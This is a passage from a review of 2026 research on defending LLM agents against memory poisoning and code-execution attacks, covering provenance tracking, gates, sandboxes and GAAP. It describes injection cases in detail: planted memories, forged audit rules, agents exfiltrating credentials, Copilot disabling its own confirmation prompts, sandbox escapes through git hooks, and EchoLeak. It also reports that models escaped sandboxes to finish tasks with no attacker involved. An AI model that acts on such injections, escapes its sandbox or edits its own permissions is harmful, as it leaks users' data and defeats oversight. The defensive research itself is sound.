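Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied false memories about the user, such as a supposed wish to have every exported file uploaded to a certain address. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the entry has no visible effect until a relevant request arrives. The attacker inserts the desired memory into a reusable injection template and hides the result in any document that the user might give to an assistant.

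Models differed greatly in how many false memories they saved. When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of those designed to change its actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of the first kind and 6.5% of the second. The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when it ran with prompts and tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

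The group then placed false memories among harmless ones and tested the later stages in new conversations. A separate model chose which memories to supply for each request. When the false memory was designed to change the assistant's actions, this model picked it for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. With that memory in context, the assistants acted on it in 60% to 89% of related requests. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but it was still high, so its resistance came mainly from refusing to store the memory.

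With all three stages combined, related requests produced the attacker's intended action in 3% to 66% of tests, depending on the model. For false preferences and beliefs, the range was 41% to 74%. Unrelated requests did so at most 5% of the time. So a user who opens a suspicious document and then tests the assistant with a few general questions would probably notice nothing.

The researchers also took attacks that had succeeded in their tests and tried them by hand on the public websites of commercial assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results show that the laboratory findings carry over to real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers tried only attacks that had already worked.

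Stronger warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. An automatically optimised warning cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored false preferences and beliefs from 95% to 6%, but an attack adapted to the warning raised it to 65%. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored no false preferences or beliefs under the same adapted attack.

### Storing an instruction without acting on it

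A model that stores an injection but doesn't act on it may appear safe. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) examined the gap between storing and acting in 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, usually with ten runs each. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them. The company's document store contains a forged rule that a copy of every outgoing email must go to an audit address, which belongs to the attacker. After two unrelated sessions, the user asks the agent to draft a project email.

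Seven models sent the attacker a copy in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so less often. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the rule, and some saved a security warning about it instead. Three other models often stored the attacker's address but leaked nothing in 40 runs each.

Those three models had sent almost no email because the user had asked only for a draft and supplied no content. Leong therefore repeated the test, supplying the content and asking the agent to send the email. GPT-5.4, which had leaked nothing before, copied the attacker on the email in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. A stored rule can therefore stay inactive until a later task triggers it. The tools were simulated and the user had explicitly asked the agent to save rules, so these figures do not estimate how often real companies would lose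 data.

Leong also tested six defences on nine open models that always stored the rule. Filters on the user's request did not check the forged document, and small classifiers that did check it failed to flag it. Removing the tool that reads stored memories stopped the leak in eight of the nine models. But in a further test on Amazon's cloud service, three models bypassed this defence by searching the document store again, finding the original forgery and following it in 33% to 98% of runs. Cleaning an agent's memory is therefore not enough if the agent can still reach the source of the injection.

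## Tying a memory's authority to its source

A false account number looks like a true one, so inspecting a memory's wording often won't show whether it is false. Several defences published in 2026 therefore check where a memory came from. This is difficult because agents rewrite what they store, and a rewritten note may no longer show its source.

### Provenance laundering

Provenance laundering happens when an agent summarises or merges outside content and the result reads as if it came from the user. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page with an instruction to resume a certain workflow whenever someone sets up monitoring. The agent saves this as the user's own workflow, and in a later task the note seems to authorise resuming it. The invoice assistant would do the same if it read a new account number in an email and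 saved it as "the account we use for this supplier".

A laundered memory can exist for a long time without causing harm. In one of the group's tests, only 8% of attacks produced the action the attacker wanted, but 99% of the summaries presented outside content as the user's history or as an approved procedure.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes two ways, besides the agent's own summaries, that an attacker's text can seem more trustworthy than it is. A trusted tool can repeat the text, so that it seems to come from the tool. An attacker can also plant several entries that agree, so that each seems to confirm the others.

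### The non-amplification rule

The rule that answers laundering is that a derived memory may never carry more authority than its least trusted source. Xu and colleagues apply it to each claim *q* in a memory, such as an account number:

auth(*q*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* is a source that supports *q* }

The only exception is a recorded event, such as a confirmation by the user, that covers the same user, target and kind of action. If a note combines a total from the company's order records with an account number from an email, the total keeps the authority of the records, but the account number has only the email's.

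Tying a memory's authority to its source extends the integrity half of the label-combining rule to data that an agent stores, rewrites and retrieves weeks later. Xu and colleagues implement this in a "non-amplification firewall". Ordinary software records each memory's source and trust level, and the model that writes the memory cannot change either, so including the words "the user confirmed this" in a note does not give it more authority.

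Before each tool call, the firewall finds the memories that support the call's arguments and takes the lowest trust level among them. Reading requires only the trust level of outside content, while navigation requires that of the user's history. Purchases, password changes and other actions with outside effects require the user's confirmation. According to the proof sketch, these rules prevent outside content alone from authorising such actions, because the model cannot raise a trust level.

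The proof assumes that the records are correct and that the software matches each argument to the right memories. In the group's tests, no unauthorised high-risk action passed the firewall when both assumptions held. When the group forged 10% of the confirmations, 9% of attacks succeeded, and when it mislabelled 10% of the actions as less risky, 11% did. Removing 20% of the source records let no attack through, because the firewall treats a missing record as untrusted, but the firewall then allowed only 81% of confirmed actions.

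### Origin-bound authority

Louck's system, TMA-NM, fixes a memory's authority when the memory is written. A monitor outside the model assigns the memory's origin based on the channel the text arrived through, such as the user's keyboard or a web request, and never on the text itself. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text is also untrusted, as is the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

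When an action would take an important value from memory, such as the payee, the monitor checks where the value came from. An untrusted value needs support from at least two independent trusted sources, or the user's fresh approval for that one action. For a supplier's new account number, the sources could be the company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank, but not emails, however many repeat the number.

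Louck modelled the system in TLA+, a language that lets a program check every state a model can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two sources. The program found an attack on gates that rely on a memory's content, or on a derivation record that rewriting can break. In this attack, the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase. The program also found an attack when the monitor did not record a memory's origin at the time of writing. With TMA-NM's rules, all 3,270 reachable states were safe. A further check found that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, but Louck extended the result to any number of memories and sessions only through an argument by hand.

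The guarantee depends on correct channel labels and independent sources. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled one trusted source, no attack succeeded. When the attacker controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring a third source reduced that rate to zero.

Across eight models, laundered memories led to the attacker's action in 68% of undefended tests and in none with TMA-NM. Louck also reports that TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that an undefended agent performed, but this result covers only actions with enough independent support. Every other legitimate action that relied on outside content needed the user's approval. Louck's version of information-flow control treated all retrieved memories as trusted, so the comparison with it does not show that CaMeL or FIDES would fail if a developer carried their labels into memory.

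### Estimating what a memory came from

If every note inherits the lowest trust level in the agent's context, most of the memory soon becomes untrusted, a problem called label creep. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) limits this by estimating how much each document in the context influenced a new note. It cryptographically signs every entry and stores links to the entries that might have contributed to it, giving each link a weight *w* between 0 and 1.

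Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. A new entry *c* inherits the worst level among the parents *p* whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

Ouyang and Hou proved that if a chain starts with an untrusted entry and every link's weight exceeds the threshold, the last entry is untrusted too. The proof is a short induction, because each strong link passes the untrusted label to the next entry. The result gives no protection when the software underestimates a link's weight, and an entry with no strong parent counts as trusted by default.

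An attacker could exploit this default with a long chain. Suppose a language model estimates the weights, and they start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each rewriting. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. If the threshold is 0.3, the untrusted label disappears at that link. An attacker could also get the agent to save a note without a recorded parent. A stricter setting denies sensitive actions based on such notes, but in the researchers' tests it also blocked a reminder that the user had stored directly.

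In Louck's test of a similar design, 47% of laundering attacks succeeded. Treating unclear origins as untrusted stopped the attacks that used the agent's own summaries, but 74% of those that used a trusted tool still succeeded. This rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

MemLineage's gate checks the source of each important argument instead of the whole context, which is an advantage in tasks that mix trusted and untrusted material. In a test of 13 simulated actions with both a trusted document and an untrusted note in context, a gate that judged the whole context blocked every action. MemLineage blocked every value from the attacker and still completed nine of the actions, in some cases by replacing the attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill.

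### Hiding memories until someone approves them

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) hides untrusted memories from the main agent, which takes the actions, so it doesn't need to estimate their influence. A reader searches the untrusted memories, and the main agent receives only a name for what the reader finds, as in Willison's dual-model design. If the main agent uses that name in a tool call, a confirmation gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's request. Approval creates a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

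The group proved two properties for a single user and checked the proofs in Lean. Action integrity means that every argument of a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that the user approved for that tool. Reasoning integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same starting point, user inputs and random choices but different untrusted memories:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ *B*(ρ₁) = *B*(ρ₂)

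DT is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the user decided, and *B* is the agent's behaviour. A hidden memory can affect *B* only by changing DT, so this is noninterference with one permitted exception.

Both theorems assume correct source labels, stored entries that nobody can alter, and a gate that displays values faithfully. Action integrity also assumes that an approval reflects what the user wants. An approval covers a value and a tool, but not the task, the date or the other arguments. If the bookkeeper approves an account number for one small bill, the assistant could therefore reuse it for a much larger payment. Each TMA-NM approval works only once, for one exact action, which is safer but interrupts the user more often.

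The group tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, an attack that plants an inactive instruction in memory through one tool call. Up to 80% of attacks succeeded against four undefended models, depending on the model and memory system. With PerMIT, at most 10% succeeded even when the gate approved everything, and none did when a language model made the decisions. The researchers did not test attacks designed to persuade that model.

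PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that an entry becomes available to everyone once enough users have approved it. For one configuration, the researchers assumed a level of reviewer accuracy and calculated that a poisoned entry has at most a 0.9% chance of passing in any one attempt. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the number of approvals each user had to give by 38%.

### Labels and gates

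A system that knows where a memory came from can show the model a label such as "untrusted", or it can enforce the label with a gate outside the model. Xu and colleagues removed the gate and found that readable source notes gave no protection on two small models. Attacks succeeded 97% and 100% of the time, compared with 87% and 100% for ordinary summaries.

In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) compared labels and gates on six models using one set of office tasks. Each run simulated 60 sessions of an assistant that keeps details about 20 invented companies, such as payout accounts and billing contacts. The user stated 20 details directly, and another 15 genuine ones arrived only in outside documents. An attacker planted 30 items in other documents. Some were instructions to copy material to an outside address, some contradicted a detail the user had given, and others supplied a detail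 the user had never mentioned. Between 1 and 40 sessions later, the user made a request that involved the same topic. Over five runs, each model faced 150 planted items.

Motwani repeated the test with no defence, with labels that the model could see, and with the same labels enforced by software. Under enforcement, an untrusted memory could not start an action, and any action that needed an untrusted value triggered a confirmation prompt. The simulated user always approved correct values and approved a planted one with 10% probability. Separate runs without an attacker measured how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user:

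| Model | Planted items saved | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, labels only | Attack success, enforced | Completed without user, no defence | Completed without user, labels only | Completed without user, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
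| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Without a defence, the models differed mostly in what they chose to save. Llama saved every planted item. The other five rarely saved bluntly worded items, such as an order to ignore an earlier setting, but most saved many items that plainly stated a false detail.

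Labels worked when a trusted entry was available. In all 990 cases where a model had both trusted and untrusted entries available and relied on one of them, it used the trusted one. The models differed when a request called for action and only untrusted entries were available. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used those entries, while Terra did in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349.

Enforcement removed this dependence on the model. The remaining 5% for Llama all came from prompts that the simulated user wrongly approved. When the user never wrongly approved a prompt, no attack succeeded on any model. Llama's rate rose to 15% when the user approved half of the planted values, but Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku stayed at zero because they asked the user for the detail instead of proposing the planted value.

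The gate changes little today for a developer whose model respects labels. But a different model, or an update to the same one, may not, and the developer would have no warning.

### What the gate costs

Under enforcement, all six models completed 86% of benign requests without the user's help. The other 14% needed it because each run of 105 requests contained 15 genuine outside details, and each detail required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. After that, the software treated the detail as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts an agent uses, not on how often it uses them.

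Llama proposed the untrusted value, which triggered about 10 confirmation prompts per 100 requests. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku instead asked an open question, which takes more effort to answer because the user has to supply the value. Llama completed 96% of requests if confirmed requests count as successes.

Both figures assume a user who always knows the right answer. A real bookkeeper who is asked for a supplier's account number might look it up in the same fraudulent email. Every outside fact in the task set was also needed at some point, and none of the facts changed.

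### Merging, expiry and retraction

Labels alone hurt the careful models more than enforcement did because of how the memory merged entries. Every five sessions, the software combined entries on the same topic and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. This follows the non-amplification rule, but it also marked the user's own statements as untrusted when they were merged with less trusted entries, so the model asked the user for the same details again. With labels only, 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user concerned something the user had already supplied.

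The enforced version never merged trusted entries with untrusted ones, and these repeated questions disappeared. Motwani cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which giving each merged memory the lowest authority among its sources cut task success to about 5%. A memory system should therefore apply the rule to individual claims and keep entries with different trust levels separate.

In both versions with labels, untrusted entries also expired after 20 sessions. This limits how long a planted entry can affect later requests, but it also deletes genuine details. Sonnet, Gemini and Llama lost no details without a defence, but under enforcement 1% to 4% of their requests needed a detail that was no longer available. Users can prevent this loss by confirming a detail, which makes it a trusted entry that does not expire.

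Retraction removes everything that came from a source once someone discovers that the source was malicious. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that contained a planted item. With labels, none of the saved items remained, but without labels 67% to 93% did, because the agent's notes did not record which document each item came from.

Motwani did not measure how many genuine memories the retraction removed. The labels applied to whole sessions, so the retraction would also have removed any genuine detail the agent noted after reading a hostile document. Finer records such as MemLineage's would reduce this loss, though underestimated links could leave some of the poison behind.

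The attacks were fixed texts that did not try to get around the defence, so the success rates without enforcement are lower bounds. Enforcement does not depend on an attack's wording, but an adaptive attacker could target the person who answers the prompts. The test also retrieved memories by exact topic name instead of by similarity, which removed one of the attacker's usual routes. Motwani wrote both the tasks and the tested version of the defences, so the defences' drawbacks could differ in a real office.

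### Limiting the influence of one entry

TMA-NM gates the agent's actions but deliberately lets untrusted memories inform its answers, so a false memory can still change what it tells the user. If the bookkeeper asks the agent when a bill is due and then pays it by hand, the gate never runs.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) limits the effect of a few bad memories on an answer. It first accepts only memories with a valid cryptographic signature. This stopped every attack in which someone wrote directly to the database, but it cannot stop poisoned memories that the agent itself saves, because the agent's software signs those too. For those cases, SMSR retrieves *m* candidate memories, draws *k* of them at random, answers the question, and repeats this five times. A language model then classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and SMSR returns an answer with the most common label.

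If *t* of the candidates are poisoned, a sample contains none of them with probability

*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The worst case is that every sample with a poisoned entry produces a malicious answer. The attacker then wins if at least three of the five samples contain one, which has probability

δ = Σ C(5, *i*) (1 − *p*)ⁱ *p*⁵⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 3, 4, 5

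With 20 candidates, samples of five and one poisoned entry, *p* is 75% and δ is 10.4%. Sharma measured 8.0%. When the agent itself wrote the poisoned entry during a conversation, the success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The bound weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries, rising to 40% with two and 68% with three. Keeping it near 10% requires about 19 candidates for every poisoned entry, which is hard when a single email can produce several notes. SMSR also needs ten model calls for each question. Each test scenario had a known correct answer and a known malicious one, which a judge would not have in real use.

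### Ranking memories by source

A less demanding way to protect answers is to rank trusted memories above untrusted ones in the search. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this in Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi helps to build. The attack used false statements, such as a wrong number of playlists, and contained no instructions. These statements made up 1.2% of the stored entries, yet the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The system's content filter blocked none of the 360 false memories.

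Aegis ranks memories by adding a trust score to a score for similarity to the question. With its standard settings, a trusted memory could outrank an untrusted one only if its similarity score was at most 0.175 lower. The false statements gained about 0.32 in similarity because their author had worded them like the expected questions, so adding the trust score made no measurable difference.

Increasing the weight of trust defeated the attack but ranked useful untrusted entries too low. The new penalty for untrusted entries was 0.245, while similarity could add at most 0.45 to an entry's score, so an untrusted entry now needed a similarity advantage of about 0.54 to outrank a trusted one. On a collection where most untrusted entries were harmless and the answers were in trusted ones, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. But when the evidence came from untrusted sources, the search returned none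 of it for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Karunanidhi found no weight that worked in both cases. A label records only the channel through which a statement arrived, so it can't distinguish a supplier's real change of address from a fraudulent one sent the same way. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the number of untrusted search results instead of lowering their scores, but has not built this version. With a limit, the model would see some outside evidence but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

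## Generated code and its execution

A program written by the model can bypass the developer-controlled software that a memory system uses to record where each note came from. The program can read any file, change any setting and open any connection that its execution environment allows, and the agent may later load whatever the program changed.

### Three routes through code

When the bookkeeper asks the invoice assistant to check a supplier's statement, the model may read the statement and then write a short program to add it up. Text in the statement can affect that program. An obvious injection might add a step that copies other suppliers' files into the output, while a subtler one might misstate how to calculate the tax.

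Untrusted text can also enter the context when a harmless program written by the model runs. If the program prints the comments in a spreadsheet, the output enters the context as a tool result, and the model may follow instructions in the comments. In Dongol's formal model of injected programs, text that such a program reads from an outside source joins the language model's context, where it can cause the language model to start another program inside the one already running.

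Code can also change files that the agent later loads as settings or instructions, such as a list of pre-approved commands or a learned skill. These changes last as long as a poisoned memory does, but they can also change the agent's permissions.

### What a program inherits

An operating system runs each program as a process under a user account. When one process starts another, the new one normally gets the same account, the same access to files and the network, and a copy of the environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. A coding agent, which edits and runs software for a programmer, therefore inherits the programmer's privileges, as Trent points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026). The operating system checks whether the account may open a file, but it has no record that a model wrote the program or that a supplier's email influenced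 the model.

An agent that can run code can do more than its list of tools shows. Removing the invoice assistant's email tool achieves little if the assistant's code can find a password in a file and connect to the mail server directly.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 that exploited these inherited privileges. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt included ordinary set-up steps, but it also told Claude to read the file containing the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Tracking the instruction's source would not have helped, since it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the theft.

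### Sandboxes and isolation

A sandbox limits what code can reach, whereas isolation limits who can influence the code. An agent can have either property without the other.

Suppose the invoice assistant runs its program in a sandbox that has no network connection or credentials and can read only one supplier's statement. The statement lists £1,240 of charges and falsely says that these exclude 20% tax. The model writes a program that adds the tax, and the program returns £1,488. The sandbox has worked as intended, but the assistant pays £248 too much. A sandbox has to return a result to be useful, and here the attacker has influenced the result that reaches the payment tool.

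A program that no outsider has influenced can still do damage if it runs without a sandbox, because the model may have made a mistake. Anthropic also reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved.

### Poisoned Variable

Dongol's agent Poisoned Variable shows how an injected program can leak a secret without calling any tool. In simplified form, the agent's plan is:

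```
secret = read_trusted()
email  = read_untrusted()   # the fence withdraws the fetch tool
send("attacker", email)
```

The plan only returns the attacker's own email, which reveals nothing. The sending tool stays available after the fence because the plan needs it. Before the last line runs, the model follows the instructions in the email and starts an injected program, which copies the secret into the variable `email`.

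In Dongol's model, an injected program works on its own copy of the plan's memory. If its changes persist, that copy replaces the original when the program ends, and the plan's last line sends the secret to the attacker. The fence cannot prevent this because the call belongs to the plan. If the software discards the copy, the last line sends the original email, and the agent is relatively secure.

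Dongol proved a general version of this result, which extends the fence theorem to programs. The agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the software discards every change an injected program makes and if, once the agent has read untrusted content, the monitor denies every call and read that such a program might attempt. This holds even if injected programs start further programs.

The condition on reads is necessary. In another example, Conditional Fetch, the injected program requests one of two web pages that the attacker hosts, depending on whether a secret is 0. The program makes no call that the fence would block, but the attacker can tell from the requested page whether the secret is 0.

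This theorem assumes that software can distinguish the injected program from the plan. In an ordinary agent, the model may write a single program containing both the user's calculation and the attacker's code. Discarding all of that program's output would also discard the answer the user wanted.

### Coding agents that changed their own settings

In 2025, GitHub Copilot could create and change files in a programmer's project without asking for approval, including the project's settings file. A single setting in that file turned off all of Copilot's confirmation prompts. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the original disclosure, demonstrates an attack in which injected text in a source file made Copilot change this setting, after which it could run commands on the programmer's computer without asking. The injected text could also have come from a web page or a tool result.

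The setting was experimental, but the standard version of the editor included it. Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025 and released a fix in August. MITRE's public catalogue entry for the vulnerability, *CVE-2025-53773*, lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10. The attack needed the model to mistake the source of a text only once, after which the changed file gave the model permissions that the user had never granted.

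A vulnerability in Cursor, another coding agent, let code escape from a sandbox in a similar way. Git, a program for tracking changes to code, can run small scripts called hooks at certain moments. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), an agent hijacked by prompt injection could write to Git's settings, including its hooks, because Cursor had not protected them properly. Git would later run the attacker's script outside the sandbox without the user's approval. Cursor fixed this in version 2.5. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a 13 February entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the severity at 8.0. An assessment attached to MITRE's record on the same day lists no known exploitation.

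The Copilot attack changed a file that controlled the agent's own behavior, while the Cursor attack used an ordinary non-AI program. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports escapes and similar bypasses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Nearly all of them left the sandbox itself intact and worked because trusted software outside it later executed or relied on something the agent had written.

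There is disagreement about how easily an attacker could use these flaws. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that an attacker can exploit them only if a programmer trusts a poisoned repository (a shared project folder). The researchers reply that this is an everyday risk for coding agent users.

Sometimes the attacker can write the settings file directly. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In one case, a programmer downloaded a repository containing a settings file with an attacker's hook. Claude Code read the file at startup, before showing the prompt about whether to trust the folder, and ran the hook. Anthropic fixed this by changing Claude Code to read such files only after the user answers.

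### Protecting code from outside influence

The most direct way to keep untrusted text out of a program is to have the model write the program before reading that text, as CaMeL does. But the program may fail because the model hasn't seen the layout of the supplier's statement. If the model reads the error message and uses it to correct the program, the statement may influence the new version through that message.

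A restricted interpreter limits what untrusted content can do by influencing generated code. It runs a small language that has no built-in operations for opening files, starting other programs or connecting to the network. Code can do these things only through tools that a monitor checks. An injected step that needs a missing operation cannot run. A small language also makes it easier to track which inputs affected each value, which is hard in a full programming language.

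The program's output should keep the labels of everything the program read. In the tax example, the amount of £1,488 would then be labelled untrusted, even though it came from the company's own sandbox and is a well-formed number. The payment tool could refuse it until somebody compares it with the purchase order. Without the label, running untrusted data through code would make it appear trusted, as summarising does.

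Write-protecting an agent's settings files prevents code from changing its permissions and instructions. Software outside the sandbox has to enforce this protection, and it has to cover hooks, task definitions and lists of tool servers as well as the main settings file. Embrace The Red warns that programmers often use several agents in one folder, so one agent may be able to change another's settings. It recommends that a person approve each file change before the agent makes it.

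Anthropic notes that a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the software must check where the link leads before deciding whether to allow access.

Agents also download plugins, and write protection does not help if the files are already wrong when they arrive. According to Trent, AIR Security disclosed a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI in September 2026. The agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin by its fingerprint but never checked that the files they received matched that fingerprint.

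### Limiting what code can reach

Anthropic's Claude Code at first asked the user to approve every command, file change and network connection. Users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox, built from operating system features, in which Claude can work without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, reports that the sandbox reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

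The sandbox lets code change files only in the current project and connect only to approved internet domains. The same limits apply to any programs the code starts. Anthropic says neither limit is enough alone, because code with unrestricted network access could send out any file it can read, and code that could change files anywhere could alter the system to regain network access.

Credentials need separate treatment because code that can read a key can use it. The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's real GitHub credential outside the sandbox. Code inside receives a substitute that works only with Anthropic's proxy, a program that relays its requests. The proxy checks details such as which branch a request would change, then attaches the real credential. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, gives its code a token for one session. Anthropic can revoke the token without affecting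 the user's own login. A thief has less time to use such a token, but it works normally until it expires or somebody revokes it.

Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has selected. A proxy restricted network traffic to approved domains, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to an approved domain.

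Anthropic had written in 2025 that sandboxing ensured a successful injection was "fully isolated". In this incident the sandbox confined the code as designed, but the malicious file still controlled what the code did. Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function available there. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that machine's session token.

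Strong sandboxes also create operational problems. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the agent could not work when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards but cannot monitor the activity live.

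### An execution environment for private data

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy), a system that guarantees only that an agent's tool calls will not disclose private data without the user's permission. GAAP does not try to control who influences the code, and it assumes that an attacker may control the model, the user's prompt and some of the tools.

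The model writes each plan in a small language with two kinds of instruction, a tool call and an "if" that chooses the next instruction. Jumping back to an earlier instruction creates a loop. GAAP stores private items under names, such as "date of birth", and the plan uses the name without containing the value. Users are supposed to use these names in their prompts too, because GAAP does not protect anything they type there.

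As the plan runs, the interpreter tracks which private items have influenced each value. It also applies program-counter labels until a branch's paths rejoin. Before a call with recipient *e*, it applies the rule

allow the call ⟺ the user has approved the pair (*d*, *e*) for every private item *d* that influenced it

If the user has not decided about a pair, GAAP prompts the user for a decision and normally saves it. If the user refuses, the plan continues with a labelled error value, so the refusal cannot leak information to an attacker.

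Data can also leave the agent and come back. For example, if the user checks in for a flight, the airline receives a passport number and may repeat it in the confirmation. GAAP logs what each outside service has received and adds that data's labels to whatever the service returns. Short descriptions of each tool, called annotations, make this more precise. One might record that a food delivery service repeats the order but never the password, or that the recipient of an email is the person addressed. An incorrect annotation could make GAAP remove a label it should have kept, so Stanley and colleagues propose that users or a public open-source project check the annotations.

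GAAP also allows replanning. With the user's permission, a plan can pass selected results to the model, which then writes another plan. Every call in the new plan carries the labels of the data the model saw.

### What GAAP prevents and what it costs

Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded against GAAP. Against an undefended agent, all seven succeeded on at least some tasks. Five succeeded on at least some tasks against an agent with a second model judging its calls, and five against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes a policy for each task. The attacks were fixed, but GAAP's rule depends on permissions rather than on the attacks' wording. The researchers had defined most of those permissions in advance.

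GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the undefended agent. It performed about as well as that agent on AgentDojo and about 10% worse on AgentDyn, where CaMeL's published score is zero. For these two benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results show how much planning in GAAP's language reduces performance, without the effect of refused disclosures.

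They also built a version that writes its plans in ordinary Python, although the available tools for tracking labels in Python are incomplete. The table compares the cost of running AgentDojo and AgentDyn once each, and the average time per task:

| | Undefended agent | GAAP | GAAP with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generated (million tokens) | 0.18 | 1.72 | 3.59 |
| Total cost | $28 | $81 | $127 |
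| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds | 382 seconds |

Much of the extra expense comes from writing branches that never run. GAAP interrupted the user 1.5 times per task, compared with 3.8 times when it did not save permissions and 0.2 times for Conseca. In one long task, saving permissions reduced the number of requests from 57 to 7. But a saved permission lets a data item go to a recipient for any purpose. If the bookkeeper once lets the assistant send a supplier the company's bank details, an injection can make a later program send them again.

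GAAP does not protect integrity, and some failures that occurred without an attacker illustrate the possible consequences. In one task, the plan used a reader model to find the most recent password-reset email. The model selected a message from an unsafe address, and the plan used that address without further checks. In the Python version, a plan used a reader model to add up the prices on a web page. The page had returned an error, but the plan required a number, so the model output $0.

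For the invoice assistant, GAAP could stop a program from sending the supplier list to a stranger, but it would not stop a payment of £1,488 instead of £1,240 if the bank already had permission to receive the data involved. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining GAAP with a system that tracks integrity, which could check whether an untrusted statement had influenced the amount.

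## Actions outside the system

In the tax example, £1,488 is only a wrong number until the assistant pays it. After that, the company can only ask the supplier to return the money. Actions outside the system can also send private information to a stranger, or publish text that an agent later reads as trusted. These harms are hard to prevent because the agent usually has permission to use the sink.

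### Information that leaves with a request

An agent can leak a customer list without an email tool by putting the list in a web address for any program to load.

An injected prompt can use the chat window to send data outside the system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 case in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and encode what it found as invisible characters in a link. The data was sent only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, and Amazon addressed a similar weakness in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

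EchoLeak, the Copilot attack that Dongol modelled, worked without the victim clicking anything. The security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the address of an image, which the chat window loads automatically.

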